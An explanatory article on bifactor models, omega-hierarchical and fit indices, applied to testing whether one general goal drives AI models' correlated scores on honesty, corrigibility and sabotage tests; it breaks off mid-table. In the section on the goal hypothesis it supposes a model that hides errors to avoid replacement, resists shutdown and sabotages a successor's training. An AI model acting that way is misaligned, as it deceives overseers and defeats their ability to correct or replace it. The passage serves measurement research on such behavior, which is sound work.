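# Bifactor Models and Omega-Hierarchical as Tests for a General Goal Factor in AI Behavior

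## What a general goal factor would look like in test data

A bifactor model is a statistical model that divides the correlations among a set of tests into a part that all the tests share and parts that only some share. Psychologists devised it in the 1930s to study mental ability, and researchers now apply it and related models to AI systems. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 AI language models on honesty, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown by humans), sabotage and other behaviors. AI models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. A bifactor model can help researchers examine whether one goal, stronger in some AI models than in others, explains this pattern.

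### Scores, correlations and factors

The data form a table with one row per respondent, here usually an AI model, and one column per test. A battery is a set of different tests that the same respondents take. An analyst first standardizes each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their standardized scores. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when respondents who score above average on one test mostly score above average on the other. The correlation matrix lists the correlations for all pairs of tests, 91 of them for a battery of 14. If all the correlations are positive, the battery shows a positive manifold.

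Factor analysis began with such a pattern. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman tested how finely children at a village school could discriminate in three senses, and three people graded the same children's intelligence. If sensory discrimination and intelligence were unrelated, about half of the nine correlations between them should have been negative. All nine were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38. After further comparisons, he treated every test of ability as an estimate of "the one great common Intellective Function".

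Spearman recognized that a correlation reveals little about its source. Two men's fortunes rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock, and the weather might correlate with sunspots through some complicated interaction of forces. He thought he could measure the common element exactly and leave its nature to "a later and very different task".

The modern form of that common element is a factor, an unobserved variable related to several tests. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. When factors are uncorrelated and scores are standardized, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The variance that none of the common factors account for is the test's unique variance, which consists of measurement error and whatever only that test measures.

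### Four models of the same correlations

Analysts draw these models as path diagrams. Squares stand for tests and circles for factors. A straight arrow from a circle to a square is a loading, and a curved double-headed arrow is a correlation that the model leaves unexplained.

The one-factor model has one circle, G, with an arrow to every square. The score on test i is xᵢ = aᵢG + uᵢ, where aᵢ is the loading and uᵢ the unique part. Since the unique parts are uncorrelated, two tests can correlate only through G, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.40, regardless of their content. This rule fails in real batteries when some tests resemble each other. Spearman ran into this problem with two Latin and two French school subjects. The element common to the Latin pair correlated at 0.86 with the element common to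 the French pair, where a single factor would require a correlation of 1.

In a correlated-factors model, each group of similar tests has its own factor, drawn as a circle, and curved arrows between the circles show how the factors correlate. An honesty factor and a corrigibility factor might correlate at 0.8, but the model doesn't explain why. A higher-order model explains such correlations by adding a general factor, G, above the group factors. Arrows run from G to each group factor and from each group factor to its tests, but not directly from G to the tests. Each group factor is Fₖ = gₖG + dₖ, where gₖ is its loading on G and dₖ is the part of it unrelated to G. Two group factors then correlate at gₖgₘ, the same product rule that applies to tests in a one-factor model. With only three group factors, there are three values of g to fit three correlations, so the higher-order model normally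 fits exactly as well as the correlated-factors model. The data can count against the general factor only when there are four or more group factors.

Bernaards's *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients* defines the bifactor model as one in which each item loads on one general factor and at most one group factor. In a path diagram, arrows run directly to the items from both the general factor, G, and the group factors. The usual version has no curved arrows, which represent correlations, because all the factors are uncorrelated.

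| Model | Score on test i | Correlation of two tests in the same group | Correlation of two tests in different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | xᵢ = aᵢG + uᵢ | aᵢaⱼ | aᵢaⱼ |
| Correlated factors | xᵢ = cᵢFₖ + uᵢ | cᵢcⱼ | cᵢcⱼφₖₘ (φₖₘ = correlation of the two factors) |
| Higher-order | xᵢ = cᵢ(gₖG + dₖ) + uᵢ | cᵢcⱼ | cᵢcⱼgₖgₘ |
| Bifactor | xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢSₖ + uᵢ | aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ | aᵢaⱼ |

*The Bi-factor Method* (Holzinger and Swineford, 1937) applied the bifactor equation to 14 tests taken by 355 people. Two of the verbal tests correlated at 0.677. Their loadings on the general factor were 0.658 and 0.576, with a product of 0.379, and their loadings on the verbal factor were 0.494 and 0.586, with a product of 0.289. The model's predicted correlation is the sum of these products, 0.668, which is 0.009 below the observed value. Across the whole battery, the general factor accounted for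 27.7% of the variance and each of the three group factors for between 6% and 9%. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.896 for a test of visual perception to 0.033 for a test of motor speed, so the general factor in a bifactor model can be almost unrelated to some of the tests.

Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship Between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, showed that a standard conversion, the Schmid-Leiman transformation, turns a higher-order model into a constrained bifactor model. Multiplying out the higher-order row of the table gives test i a general loading of cᵢgₖ and a group loading of cᵢ√(1 − gₖ²). Because cᵢ cancels, the ratio of the two is the same for every test in a group, while in an unconstrained bifactor model the ratio can vary. Holzinger and Swineford mention that the original formulation of their theory made the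 group loadings proportional to the general ones, but that the analysis does not need this.

All four models are decades old. Liao (2018) dates the multiple-factor model to 1931 and the second-order model to 1944. Researchers then rarely used the bifactor model for decades. Reise (2012), in *The Rediscovery of Bifactor Measurement Models*, described its return as a way to handle items that measure more than one thing. Eid (2017) searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, for the term and found 44 results for 1937 to 1996 and 249 for 2009 to 2014.

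### Components, rotation and fit

Principal component analysis, the method Petrova and Burden used, is easy to confuse with factor analysis. A component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to give the sum as much variance as possible. It therefore includes some of the tests' unique variance, whereas a common factor accounts only for the variance they share. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.30, the first component accounts for 37% of their variance and a common factor accounts for 30%. When all the correlations are positive, the first component must also have a positive weight on every test. Positive weights therefore follow from the positive manifold and add no evidence about its cause.

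Parallel analysis is a way to decide how many components or factors to keep. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue (the variance it accounts for, in units of one test's variance) exceeds nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. This guards against keeping components that arise by chance, but it doesn't show whether a component that passes is a goal or something else.

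With two or more factors, the correlations do not fix a unique set of loadings, so analysts rotate the factors to a position where the loadings are easier to interpret. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, and an ordinary one that looks for separate groups of tests can spread a general factor thinly over all the groups. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, so a general factor will show up as correlations among the group factors. Bifactor rotations instead aim for one general factor alongside the group factors.

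An analyst who has settled in advance which test loads on which factor can ask how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. Four measures recur in this literature:

- Chi-square tests whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce. In big samples it rejects models over trivial mismatches.
- CFI, the comparative fit index, places a model between a baseline in which no tests correlate (0) and perfect fit (1).
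- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, expresses misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. In Replication Index's *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022), a higher-order model with four group factors has an RMSEA of 0.071 on data where a one-factor model has 0.132.
- BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each free parameter that grows with the number of respondents. It serves only to compare models of the same data, and lower is again better.

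A poor value on a fit index such as CFI does not show that a general factor is weak. In a separate paper, Reise and his co-authors point out that one-factor models routinely fail by the standards of such indices, even where treating the tests as measures of one thing would barely distort the estimates a researcher cares about. Even when the fit is good, the index does not identify what the general factor is.

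### What the goal hypothesis predicts

A general goal factor is a general factor interpreted as differences in how strongly AI systems hold one goal that influences their behavior on all the tests. Suppose some AI models are more strongly disposed than others to protect their own influence over events. A model with a strong disposition of this kind should hide an error if admitting it would lead to its replacement, resist shutdown, and sabotage a project meant to train its successor. Tests of these three behaviors would involve different subjects and actions, but the same goal would influence the results of all three.

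The hypothesis requires every test in the battery to load substantially on the general factor. Loadings on tests that look different are the strongest evidence, because two honesty tests with similar wording will correlate under almost any theory, while a correlation between admitting a bookkeeping error and leaving a rival's training run alone is harder to explain without a common cause. A battery with loadings like Holzinger and Swineford's, which range from 0.033 to 0.896, would not meet the requirement, even if the model fitted well.

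The direction of each loading matters as much as its size, and researchers have to predict it from the hypothesized goal before looking at the data. Holzinger and Swineford assumed that mental tests correlate positively or very nearly so, and advised reversing the sign of any test that correlated negatively with most of the others. For arithmetic and vocabulary, this only changes how the scores are recorded. In a test of a goal, it would discard a refutation, because the hypothesis rules out loadings in the wrong direction. It would also help to include tests whose results don't affect the goal, such as honesty about a trivial fact. A goal factor should have loadings near zero on these tests, while a factor reflecting an ability or general polish should load on them as well.

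A general goal might affect each behavior directly, as in a bifactor model, or through narrower dispositions such as honesty and deference, as in a higher-order model. The hypothesis allows either structure, but it requires the general factor to account for much of the variance the tests share. Two coefficients measure this. Omega-hierarchical is the share of the variance in the battery's total score that is due to the general factor, and explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors together explain. Bernaards recommends treating omega-hierarchical as an aid to thinking rather than a decision procedure, which seems right for goals because other causes can produce high values just as well.

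### Other sources of the same pattern

Scores on different behaviors can correlate for reasons other than a general goal factor. The most obvious is capability. A more capable AI model is better at understanding scenarios, keeping track of long conversations and noticing manipulative requests, which can raise its scores on both honesty and corrigibility. Overall training effort can also produce a correlation. A developer that spends heavily on safety may train separately against deception, sabotage and privacy violations. Its AI models will then score high on all three, and the scores will correlate across developers even if nothing inside any AI model connects the behaviors. A shared judge can have the same effect. If one language model grades every transcript and favors a cautious tone, AI models with that tone will score higher on every test. Petrova and Burden discuss capability and similar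 training as possible explanations of their result, and acknowledge that AI judges may have systematic blind spots.

Spearman had versions of these worries. He feared that the people who graded his schoolchildren had "been warped by the same prejudices". He compared two corrections for measurement error that such prejudice would have pulled apart, found 0.60 and 0.54, judged the gap small, and kept the lower figure. For outside influences such as age he used what is now the partial correlation, which estimates how two tests i and j would correlate among respondents who are equal on a third variable v:

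(rᵢⱼ − rᵢᵥrⱼᵥ) / √((1 − rᵢᵥ²)(1 − rⱼᵥ²))

If two alignment tests correlate at 0.50 and each correlates at 0.70 with capability, the formula reduces their correlation to 0.02, which leaves almost nothing for a goal to explain. The correction can also raise a correlation, as it did in one of Spearman's schools, where controlling for age raised the correlation between pitch discrimination and school performance from 0.45 to 0.69. If the most capable AI models also have the strongest goal, controlling for capability removes most of the evidence for that goal.

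No version of the method can detect a goal that all the AI models pursue equally strongly, because factors describe differences between respondents. If all 24 AI models shared such a goal, it would shift each test's average but leave the correlations unchanged, since standardizing subtracts the average from every score. Petrova and Burden had to drop 27 scenarios from their analysis because all the AI models had received identical scores on them. Dropping such scenarios removes uniform behavior from the analysis, whether good or bad. A researcher who suspects a goal common to all current AI models has to look at the level of the scores, or compare variants of one AI model that differ in how strongly they hold the goal.

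## How omega-hierarchical and explained common variance are calculated

Analysts calculate both coefficients from the loadings of a bifactor model. In an invented example, many AI models take nine tests, three each of honesty, corrigibility and sabotage. The sabotage tests are scored so that a higher score means less sabotage. Pairs of tests correlate at 0.64 within a group and at 0.36 between groups.

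### The Schmid-Leiman transformation

The usual way to reach bifactor loadings is to fit a higher-order model first and then convert it with the transformation that Schmid and Leiman published in 1957. For the invented battery this takes five steps:

1. Each test's loading on its group factor is 0.80, because two equal loadings must multiply to 0.64.
2. Tests from different groups correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 × φ, where φ is the correlation between two group factors. For this to equal 0.36, φ must be 0.5625.
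3. Each group factor's loading on the general factor is √0.5625 = 0.75, again because two equal loadings must multiply to the correlation.
4. A test's general loading is the product of the two loadings on the path from the general factor to the test: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.
5. The general factor accounts for 0.5625 of each group factor's variance and leaves 0.4375. A test's loading on the leftover part is 0.80 × √0.4375 = 0.53.

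Squaring the loadings splits each test's variance into 0.36 from the general factor, 0.28 from the group factor, and 0.36 unique to the test. The new loadings reproduce the original correlations of 0.64 (0.36 + 0.28) between tests in the same group and 0.36 between tests in different groups, which share only the general factor.

### From loadings to coefficients

Roderick McDonald introduced two omega coefficients, and both concern the total score, which here is the sum of the nine standardized scores. The variance of that sum equals the sum of all 81 entries in the correlation matrix, 39.96. It has three parts:

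- The general factor contributes the square of the summed general loadings, (9 × 0.60)² = 29.16.
- Each group factor contributes the square of its own summed loadings, (3 × 0.53)² = 2.52, which makes 7.56 for the three groups.
- The unique parts contribute 9 × 0.36 = 3.24.

Omega-total is the share of this variance that comes from all the common factors together, (29.16 + 7.56) / 39.96 = 0.92. Omega-hierarchical counts only the general factor:

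omega-hierarchical = (Σaᵢ)² / V = 29.16 / 39.96 = 0.73

Here aᵢ is the general loading of test i and V is the variance of the total score. The square root of omega-hierarchical is the correlation between the total score and the general factor, which is 0.85 in this case. Ranking AI models by their total score therefore ranks them fairly well on the general factor, whatever that factor represents.

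Explained common variance, or ECV, ignores the total score. It compares squared loadings, with bᵢ as the group loading:

ECV = Σaᵢ² / (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²) = 3.24 / 5.76 = 0.56

If the denominator also includes the unique variance, the general factor's share falls to 3.24 / 9, or 36%. A researcher could truthfully write that the general factor explains 36%, 56% or 73% of the variance in the same battery, because each figure uses a different denominator. Only the 73% figure refers to variance in the total score.

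Some analysts use the name ECV for a different ratio, the variance of the first unrotated factor divided by the variance of all the factors. Revelle and Condon define ECV this way in *unidim* and note that it measures only how large the first factor is compared with the others. In the invented battery, the first unrotated factor includes some of the variance that tests share within groups, so this version of ECV is 0.71 instead of 0.56.

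Omega-hierarchical and ECV can rank two batteries in opposite orders. Revelle and Condon reproduce an example by Jensen and Weng with nine ability tests in three groups and general loadings from 0.72 down to 0.28. Its omega-hierarchical is 0.69, lower than the invented battery's 0.73, but its ECV, calculated from the same loadings, is 0.68, higher than the invented battery's 0.56. The ability tests have more unique variance, which lowers omega-hierarchical but is not included in ECV.

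### Longer batteries and Cronbach's alpha

Omega-hierarchical sums the loadings before squaring them, so a longer battery raises the coefficient even if the tests are no better. The general factor's contribution to the variance of the total score grows with the square of the number of tests, while the unique contribution grows only in proportion to the number of tests. If the researcher adds tests of the same kind until each of the three groups has twelve, omega-hierarchical rises from 0.73 to 0.78 and ECV stays at 0.56.

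As more tests are added to the same three groups, the unique variance becomes negligible, but the group factors' contribution grows as fast as the general factor's. Omega-hierarchical therefore approaches a limit equal to its ratio to omega-total, which is 0.79 here. Raising it further requires new groups. If the 36 tests fall into twelve groups of three, omega-hierarchical is 0.92, again with no change in any loading.

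Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used measure of a scale's reliability, depends even more on length. For standardized scores it needs only the number of tests, k, and their average correlation, r̄:

alpha = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

The nine-test battery has an average correlation of 0.43 and an alpha of 0.87. The formula for alpha does not use the pattern of the correlations, so alpha cannot distinguish one strong general factor from several strong group factors. The table gives the coefficients for the invented battery and some others with 36 tests. The last column is the general factor's share of all the variance in the individual tests.

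| Battery | General loading | Group loading | Alpha | Omega-total | Omega-hierarchical | ECV | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tests, 3 groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 36 tests, 3 groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 36 tests, 12 groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 36 tests, 3 groups | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9% |
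| 36 tests, 12 groups | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 9% |
| 36 tests, 3 groups | 0 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the fourth row, alpha is 0.90, which most researchers would welcome, but the general factor accounts for a fifth of the common variance and less than half of the variance in the total score. The last two rows both have an alpha of 0.82, although one battery has an omega-hierarchical of 0.67 and the other has no general factor.

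The same thing happens with real questionnaires. Revelle and Condon took 25 personality items that 2,800 people had answered and built scales that mixed items from two, three or all five of the major personality traits. Alpha and omega-total for these scales were between 0.71 and 0.84, while omega-hierarchical was far lower. O’Connor (2026), in *Coefficient descriptions*, a guide to an R package, quotes the methodologist McNeish's explanation that items that measure different things can still be highly interrelated. The same caution applies to the alpha of 0.978 that Petrova and Burden report for AI models.

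### Cut-offs and the question they answer

The best-known benchmarks for how high the coefficients have to be come from Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*. They examined when a researcher can ignore the group factors and treat a battery as measuring one thing. They constructed 120 correlation matrices from bifactor models with known loadings, in which the general factor had a true relation of 0.50 to an outside criterion. They then fitted a one-factor model to each matrix and recorded its estimate of that relation. The lowest estimate was 0.33. They regarded an estimate below 0.45, which is more than 10% too low, as severely biased.

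The size of the shortfall depended on ECV and on the percentage of uncontaminated correlations, or PUC. A correlation is uncontaminated if the two tests belong to different groups, because then only the general factor produces it. The nine-test battery has 36 pairs of tests, and 27 of them are across groups, so its PUC is 75%. With 36 tests in three groups PUC is 69%, and with 36 tests in twelve groups it is 94%. A one-factor model has to fit all the correlations, so when most of them are uncontaminated, its loadings stay close to the true general loadings. ECV, PUC and their interaction accounted for 94% of the variation in the estimates, and adding omega-hierarchical raised this only to 95%.

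Reise and colleagues concluded that the strength of the general factor matters less when PUC is above 80%. For lower PUC values, they suggested an ECV above 0.60 and an omega-hierarchical above 0.70 as tentative benchmarks. In *Evaluating bifactor models*, Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland (2016) offered a simpler rule that a battery is essentially unidimensional if ECV and PUC are both above 0.70. They also complained more broadly that researchers who use bifactor models tend to report the models' superior fit without calculating the coefficients.

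The invented battery shows how rough these benchmarks are. It passes on omega-hierarchical but fails both ECV rules, though it passes them if the analyst uses the first-factor version of ECV. The most similar case in the 2013 study had nine tests in three groups, with general loadings of 0.6 and group loadings of 0.5. Its ECV of 0.59 just missed the benchmark, yet the estimated relation was 0.46, within the limit Reise and colleagues had set. They acknowledge that their matrices were unusually clean, with equal-sized groups and no test loading on two groups.

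A more basic limitation for anyone looking for a goal is that all 120 matrices were built with a general factor, with loadings between 0.3 and 0.7. The study measured how much harm it does to ignore the group factors when a general factor is present, so its benchmarks cannot show whether a new battery contains a general factor, let alone what produced it. Reise, Bonifay and Haviland list the questions that these methods address, none of which is about causes: how far total scores reflect one construct, whether subscale scores are worth reporting, how much reliable information the subscales add, and whether a one-factor model is adequate.

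The coefficients depend only on the correlations, so they cannot show what causes them. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, criticizes psychologists for treating general factors as real things without examining alternative models. One alternative Revelle mentions is the sampling theory of Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman. According to this theory, each test draws on many small independent elements, and two tests correlate because they happen to share some of them.

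Sampling from a very large pool of equally important elements can reproduce the invented battery's correlations exactly. Each of the three groups uses a random 56.25% of the pool, and each test uses a random 64% of its group's elements. Two tests in the same group then share 64% of their elements and correlate at 0.64, while two tests in different groups share 36% and correlate at 0.36. Omega-hierarchical is still 0.73 and ECV is still 0.56, but only about 0.3% of the elements are used in all nine tests. In an AI model, the elements might be thousands of separate habits that training instilled one at a time. A general factor would still summarize the correlations correctly, even though no single goal would be causing them.

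### Estimating the coefficients from data

With real data, the loadings must be estimated, and the results depend partly on the method. In the exploratory approach, the analyst infers from the data which tests belong together. R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation* describes the most familiar version, the omega function in Revelle's psych package. The function extracts group factors, rotates them obliquely, factors the correlations between them, and applies the Schmid-Leiman transformation. In the confirmatory approach, the analyst specifies in advance which tests belong to which group and estimates the bifactor loadings directly.

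The two routes give practically the same result when the data are well behaved, but otherwise the confirmatory route can produce impossible values, such as tests explaining more than 100% of a factor's variance. Bell, Chalmers and Flora (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Model Misspecification on Coefficient Omega Estimates*, note that the accuracy of omega likely depends on whether the analyst has specified the right model. Good fit doesn't show which model is right. In simulations for a dissertation, Petras found that variants of the bifactor model can fit equally well, so even basic conclusions may depend on which variant the analyst chooses.

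Exploratory methods can also be used to calculate omega-hierarchical, and O'Connor's package produces seven versions of it from different transformations and rotations. In simulations by Garcia-Garzon and colleagues, which O'Connor cites, a method called SLiD was the most accurate of six under most conditions. SLiD starts from a Schmid-Leiman solution, marks the group loadings that look negligible, rotates the factors to bring those loadings close to zero, and repeats the process. PUC is harder to apply to exploratory results because it assumes that each test loads exactly zero on the other groups' factors, and exploratory methods rarely give exact zeros.

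The omega function looks for three group factors unless the analyst asks for another number. With only two, the correlations between tests don't determine omega-hierarchical. For example, if six tests in two groups each load 0.80 on their own group factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.36, any two second-order loadings that multiply to 0.36 will reproduce the data. By default the software sets both loadings to 0.60, which gives an omega-hierarchical of 0.47. An optional setting equates the general factor with the first group factor, which changes the loadings to 1 and 0.36 and raises omega-hierarchical to 0.60. Short batteries often have this problem, since Revelle and Condon put the minimum for a proper higher-order solution at six tests.

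By default, the omega function also reverses any test that has a negative loading on the general factor and marks it with a minus sign. This can hide a failed prediction when testing a goal hypothesis, which predicts the direction of every loading. Suppose the three sabotage tests in the invented battery had general loadings of −0.60 when the hypothesis predicted +0.60. Omega-hierarchical is 0.23 if the tests are scored as predicted, but 0.73 after the automatic reversal, the same as if the prediction had come true. ECV is 0.56 either way because it uses squared loadings, which removes the sign. Revelle warns in R Documentation that arbitrary reversals can overestimate the general factor, and recommends that analysts specify the scoring directions themselves.

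The extraction method and the type of correlation can also push the estimates upward. Loadings from principal components are too large because components include unique variance. For pass-or-fail tests, analysts often use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how two tests would correlate if their scores were continuous. Simulations suggest that these correlations make the factor structure clearer but inflate omega.

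Most simulations in this literature use at least 100 respondents, and often 500 or more. AI batteries can have far fewer. With 24 respondents, as in Petrova and Burden's study, an observed correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.67. With 500 respondents, the interval is 0.28 to 0.43. If the true correlation were at the bottom of the wider interval, the invented battery would have no general factor, and if it were at the top, group factors would be unnecessary. Combining the battery's 27 correlations of this kind removes only some of the error, because the same 24 AI models supply all of them.

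A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for omega-hierarchical. The software repeatedly draws respondents at random with replacement to build a new table of the original size, then reruns the entire analysis on each table. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. The omega function runs the analysis only once by default, so an analyst has to request the bootstrap. The interval covers only the error from having a limited sample of respondents, not uncertainty about the choice of estimator or the number of group factors. It will also be too narrow if many of the AI models are closely related, because the bootstrap treats them as independent.

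### What the software returns when no general factor exists

The omega function returns a value whether or not the battery has a general factor. Revelle and Condon simulated the scores of 500 respondents on batteries made from two unrelated factors. Omega-hierarchical was between 0.05 and 0.11, close to the correct value of zero, while alpha was as high as 0.79. ECV, in its first-factor version, was between 0.46 and 0.58. Two equally strong unrelated factors should give an ECV of around a half, so a value of this size is not evidence of a general factor on its own.

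Omega-hierarchical did much worse in the opposite situation. When the simulated scores came from a single general factor, batteries of 6 to 24 tests gave values from 0.11 to 0.76. The lowest value came from 24 tests with strong loadings and an alpha of 0.93. This probably happened because the software was fitting several group factors to data that contained only noise beyond the general factor. A low omega-hierarchical can therefore mean either that a battery has no general factor or that the general factor is its only factor.

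False positives also occur. An example in the psych manual has eight items and two unrelated factors. The default search for three group factors misidentifies the structure, while a search for two correctly shows that there is no general factor. But if the analyst then chooses the setting that equates the general factor with the first group factor, omega is falsely high. For six tests in two unrelated groups of three, all with loadings of 0.80, this setting gives the supposed general factor loadings of 0.80 on three tests and zero on the other three. Omega-hierarchical is then 0.42 instead of zero.

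In *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable*, Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues compared seven ways of estimating omega-hierarchical on simulated data, and some of the estimates were misleading in this way. They advise analysts to look at the general loadings before calculating the coefficient. If only a small subset of the tests has substantial loadings, there is probably no general factor. In the six-test example, three zeros in the general column would show this.

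## Why bifactor models fit better: evidence from cognitive test batteries

When researchers fit a bifactor model and a higher-order model to the same battery of mental ability tests, the bifactor model nearly always fits better. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, compared the two models 166 times, using 58 datasets from 31 batteries, covering 1.7 million test takers. The bifactor model had the better CFI in 165 comparisons and the better RMSEA in 156. Its median CFI was 0.92, against 0.85 for the higher-order model, and its median RMSEA was 0.085, against 0.113. The comparisons are not independent, because Cucina and Byle analyzed some datasets several times. For instance, when a group had only two tests, they tried four ways of handling it and reported all four.

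Cucina and Byle concluded that general ability directly affects performance on each test, instead of working only through narrower abilities such as verbal skill. But the bifactor model is more flexible than the higher-order model, so it can fit better even when a higher-order structure produced the data. If an AI researcher found the same difference in fit, it would not be enough to show that a general goal directly affects behavior on each test.

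### What the bifactor model leaves free

The higher-order model is nested in the bifactor model, so the bifactor model can reproduce any correlations that the higher-order model can, and others too. The bifactor model's chi-square therefore cannot be higher on the same data. The two models differ because the higher-order model imposes the proportionality constraint, which requires all the tests in a group to have the same ratio of group to general loading. In the invented nine-test battery, with general loadings of 0.60 and group loadings of 0.53, the ratio is 0.88 for every test.

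For nine tests in three groups, dropping this constraint adds six parameters. Nine tests have 45 variances and covariances. The higher-order model uses 21 parameters to reproduce them (nine loadings on the group factors, three loadings of the group factors on the general factor, and nine unique variances), leaving 24 degrees of freedom. The bifactor model uses 27 (nine general loadings, nine group loadings and nine unique variances), leaving 18. Each group accounts for two of the six extra parameters because, under the constraint, the ratio of general to group loading for one test determines the ratio for the other two.

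The constraint follows from the assumption that the general factor affects tests only through the group factors. Suppose a goal affects honesty tests only by making an AI model less honest overall. A test that loads twice as heavily on honesty as another must then also load twice as heavily on the goal. The constraint fails if the goal has an additional effect on one of the tests, perhaps because answering honestly on that test would get the AI model replaced. According to Cucina and Byle, the psychologist Gignac thinks the assumption of equal ratios is probably untenable and that anyone who uses the higher-order model should justify it.

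### How small omissions produce a better fit

Direct effects of a general factor can break the constraint, and so can the minor links between tests that real batteries contain but neither model includes. Researchers call these links unmodeled complexity. They include cross-loadings, where a test also loads on a second group factor, and correlated residuals, where the unique parts of two tests correlate, for example because both use similar wording.

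Suppose the higher-order model is right about the invented battery, except that similar wording raises the correlation between two of the honesty tests from 0.64 to 0.74. The bifactor model can reproduce the new correlations exactly by keeping the general loadings at 0.60 and setting the group loadings to 0.62 for these two tests and 0.45 for the third. The higher-order model cannot, because higher loadings on the honesty factor would also raise the two tests' correlations with the corrigibility and sabotage tests, and those correlations have not changed. The bifactor model therefore fits perfectly even though the general factor has no direct effect on any test.

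In a bifactor model with three groups of three tests, each group's three loadings on its group factor can reproduce almost any set of three correlations within that group. Only the 27 correlations between groups can therefore provide evidence against the model. The nine general loadings have to reproduce these correlations, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom.

An omitted cross-loading has a similar effect, although the bifactor model absorbs only part of it. Suppose the first honesty test loads 0.80 on honesty and 0.20 on corrigibility, and an analyst fits both models without the cross-loading. To simplify the arithmetic, the analyst fixes the other eight tests' loadings at their true values.

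1. The cross-loading raises the test's correlations with the other honesty tests from 0.64 to 0.73, with the corrigibility tests from 0.36 to 0.52, and with the sabotage tests from 0.36 to 0.45.
2. The higher-order model has only one loading with which to reproduce all three values. It would have to be 0.91 for the honesty tests, 1.16 for the corrigibility tests and 1.00 for the sabotage tests. The best compromise is 0.99, which misses the correlations with the honesty tests by 0.06 and those with the corrigibility tests by 0.07.
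3. The bifactor model has two loadings for the test. A general loading of 0.81 predicts a correlation of 0.485 with every test outside the group, which is 0.035 away from both 0.52 and 0.45.
4. The general factor also contributes 0.485 to the correlations with the other honesty tests. A group loading of 0.46 supplies the remaining 0.245, so these correlations match exactly.

The sum of the squared errors is 70% smaller in the bifactor model. The ratio of group to general loading is 0.57 for the first honesty test and 0.88 for the other two, a difference that an analyst could easily mistake for a direct effect of the general factor. The first test's general loading is also higher than its true correlation with the general factor, 0.75, because part of its specific link with corrigibility is counted as general variance.

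Mansolf and Reise (2017), in *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable*, explained the problem in terms of tetrads, which compare two products of correlations among four tests. Take tests 1, 2 and 3 from one group and test 4 from another. Under the higher-order model,

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

because both sides multiply the same loadings. Under the bifactor model, the equality holds only if tests 2 and 3 have the same ratio of group to general loading. Mansolf and Reise proved that data can distinguish the two models only to the degree that they violate constraints of this kind. A true bifactor structure with unequal ratios violates them, but so does a higher-order structure with an omitted cross-loading or correlated residual. In the wording example, the two products are 0.27 and 0.23. Nothing in those numbers indicates whether the wording or a direct effect of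 the general factor is responsible.

A factor model can also omit groupings among the respondents. Strauss and Preacher point out that researchers often fit ordinary factor models to data from respondents who probably belong to clusters. They also note that a bifactor structure fit well or best in all the analyses they cite. AI models from the same developer form such a cluster.

### Simulations in which the true model is known

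Since nobody knows the true structure of a real battery, researchers have studied the problem with simulated data. Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, generated scores from a higher-order structure and then fitted both models. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015), in *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models*, describe the design. There were three datasets of 500 simulated respondents each, with three group factors and loadings similar to those of 21 real cognitive tests:

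- The first dataset had no unmodeled complexity. CFI, RMSEA and SRMR (the standardized root mean square residual, a typical gap between observed and predicted correlations) were identical for the two models.
- The second had six correlated residuals of 0.1 and three cross-loadings of 0.2. The bifactor model fitted better.
- The third had four correlated residuals of 0.2, six of 0.1, and six cross-loadings of 0.2. The bifactor model again fitted better.

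Murray and Johnson concluded that the bifactor model fits better, but "not necessarily because it is a better description of ability structure". Their fitted higher-order model was also wrong because it omitted the cross-loadings and correlated residuals. In *Why do bi-factor models outperform higher-order g factor models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) note that it was still closer to the truth than the better-fitting bifactor model. The study's main weakness is that each condition had only one dataset, so we can't tell how much of the results is due to chance.

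Morgan and colleagues fixed this by drawing 1,000 samples for each condition, but they left out unmodeled complexity. They took the true loadings from published studies of cognitive ability, simulated 200 or 800 respondents on 10 or 12 tests in four groups, and fitted bifactor, correlated-factors and higher-order models to every sample. The table gives the results for 12 tests and 800 respondents when the higher-order model was true. TLI, the Tucker-Lewis index, is similar to CFI but adjusts more for the number of parameters. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is similar to BIC but has a lighter penalty. The percentages include only samples in which one model alone fit best.

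| Measure | Samples with a sole best model | Bifactor | Correlated factors | Higher-order (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 195 of 1,000 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
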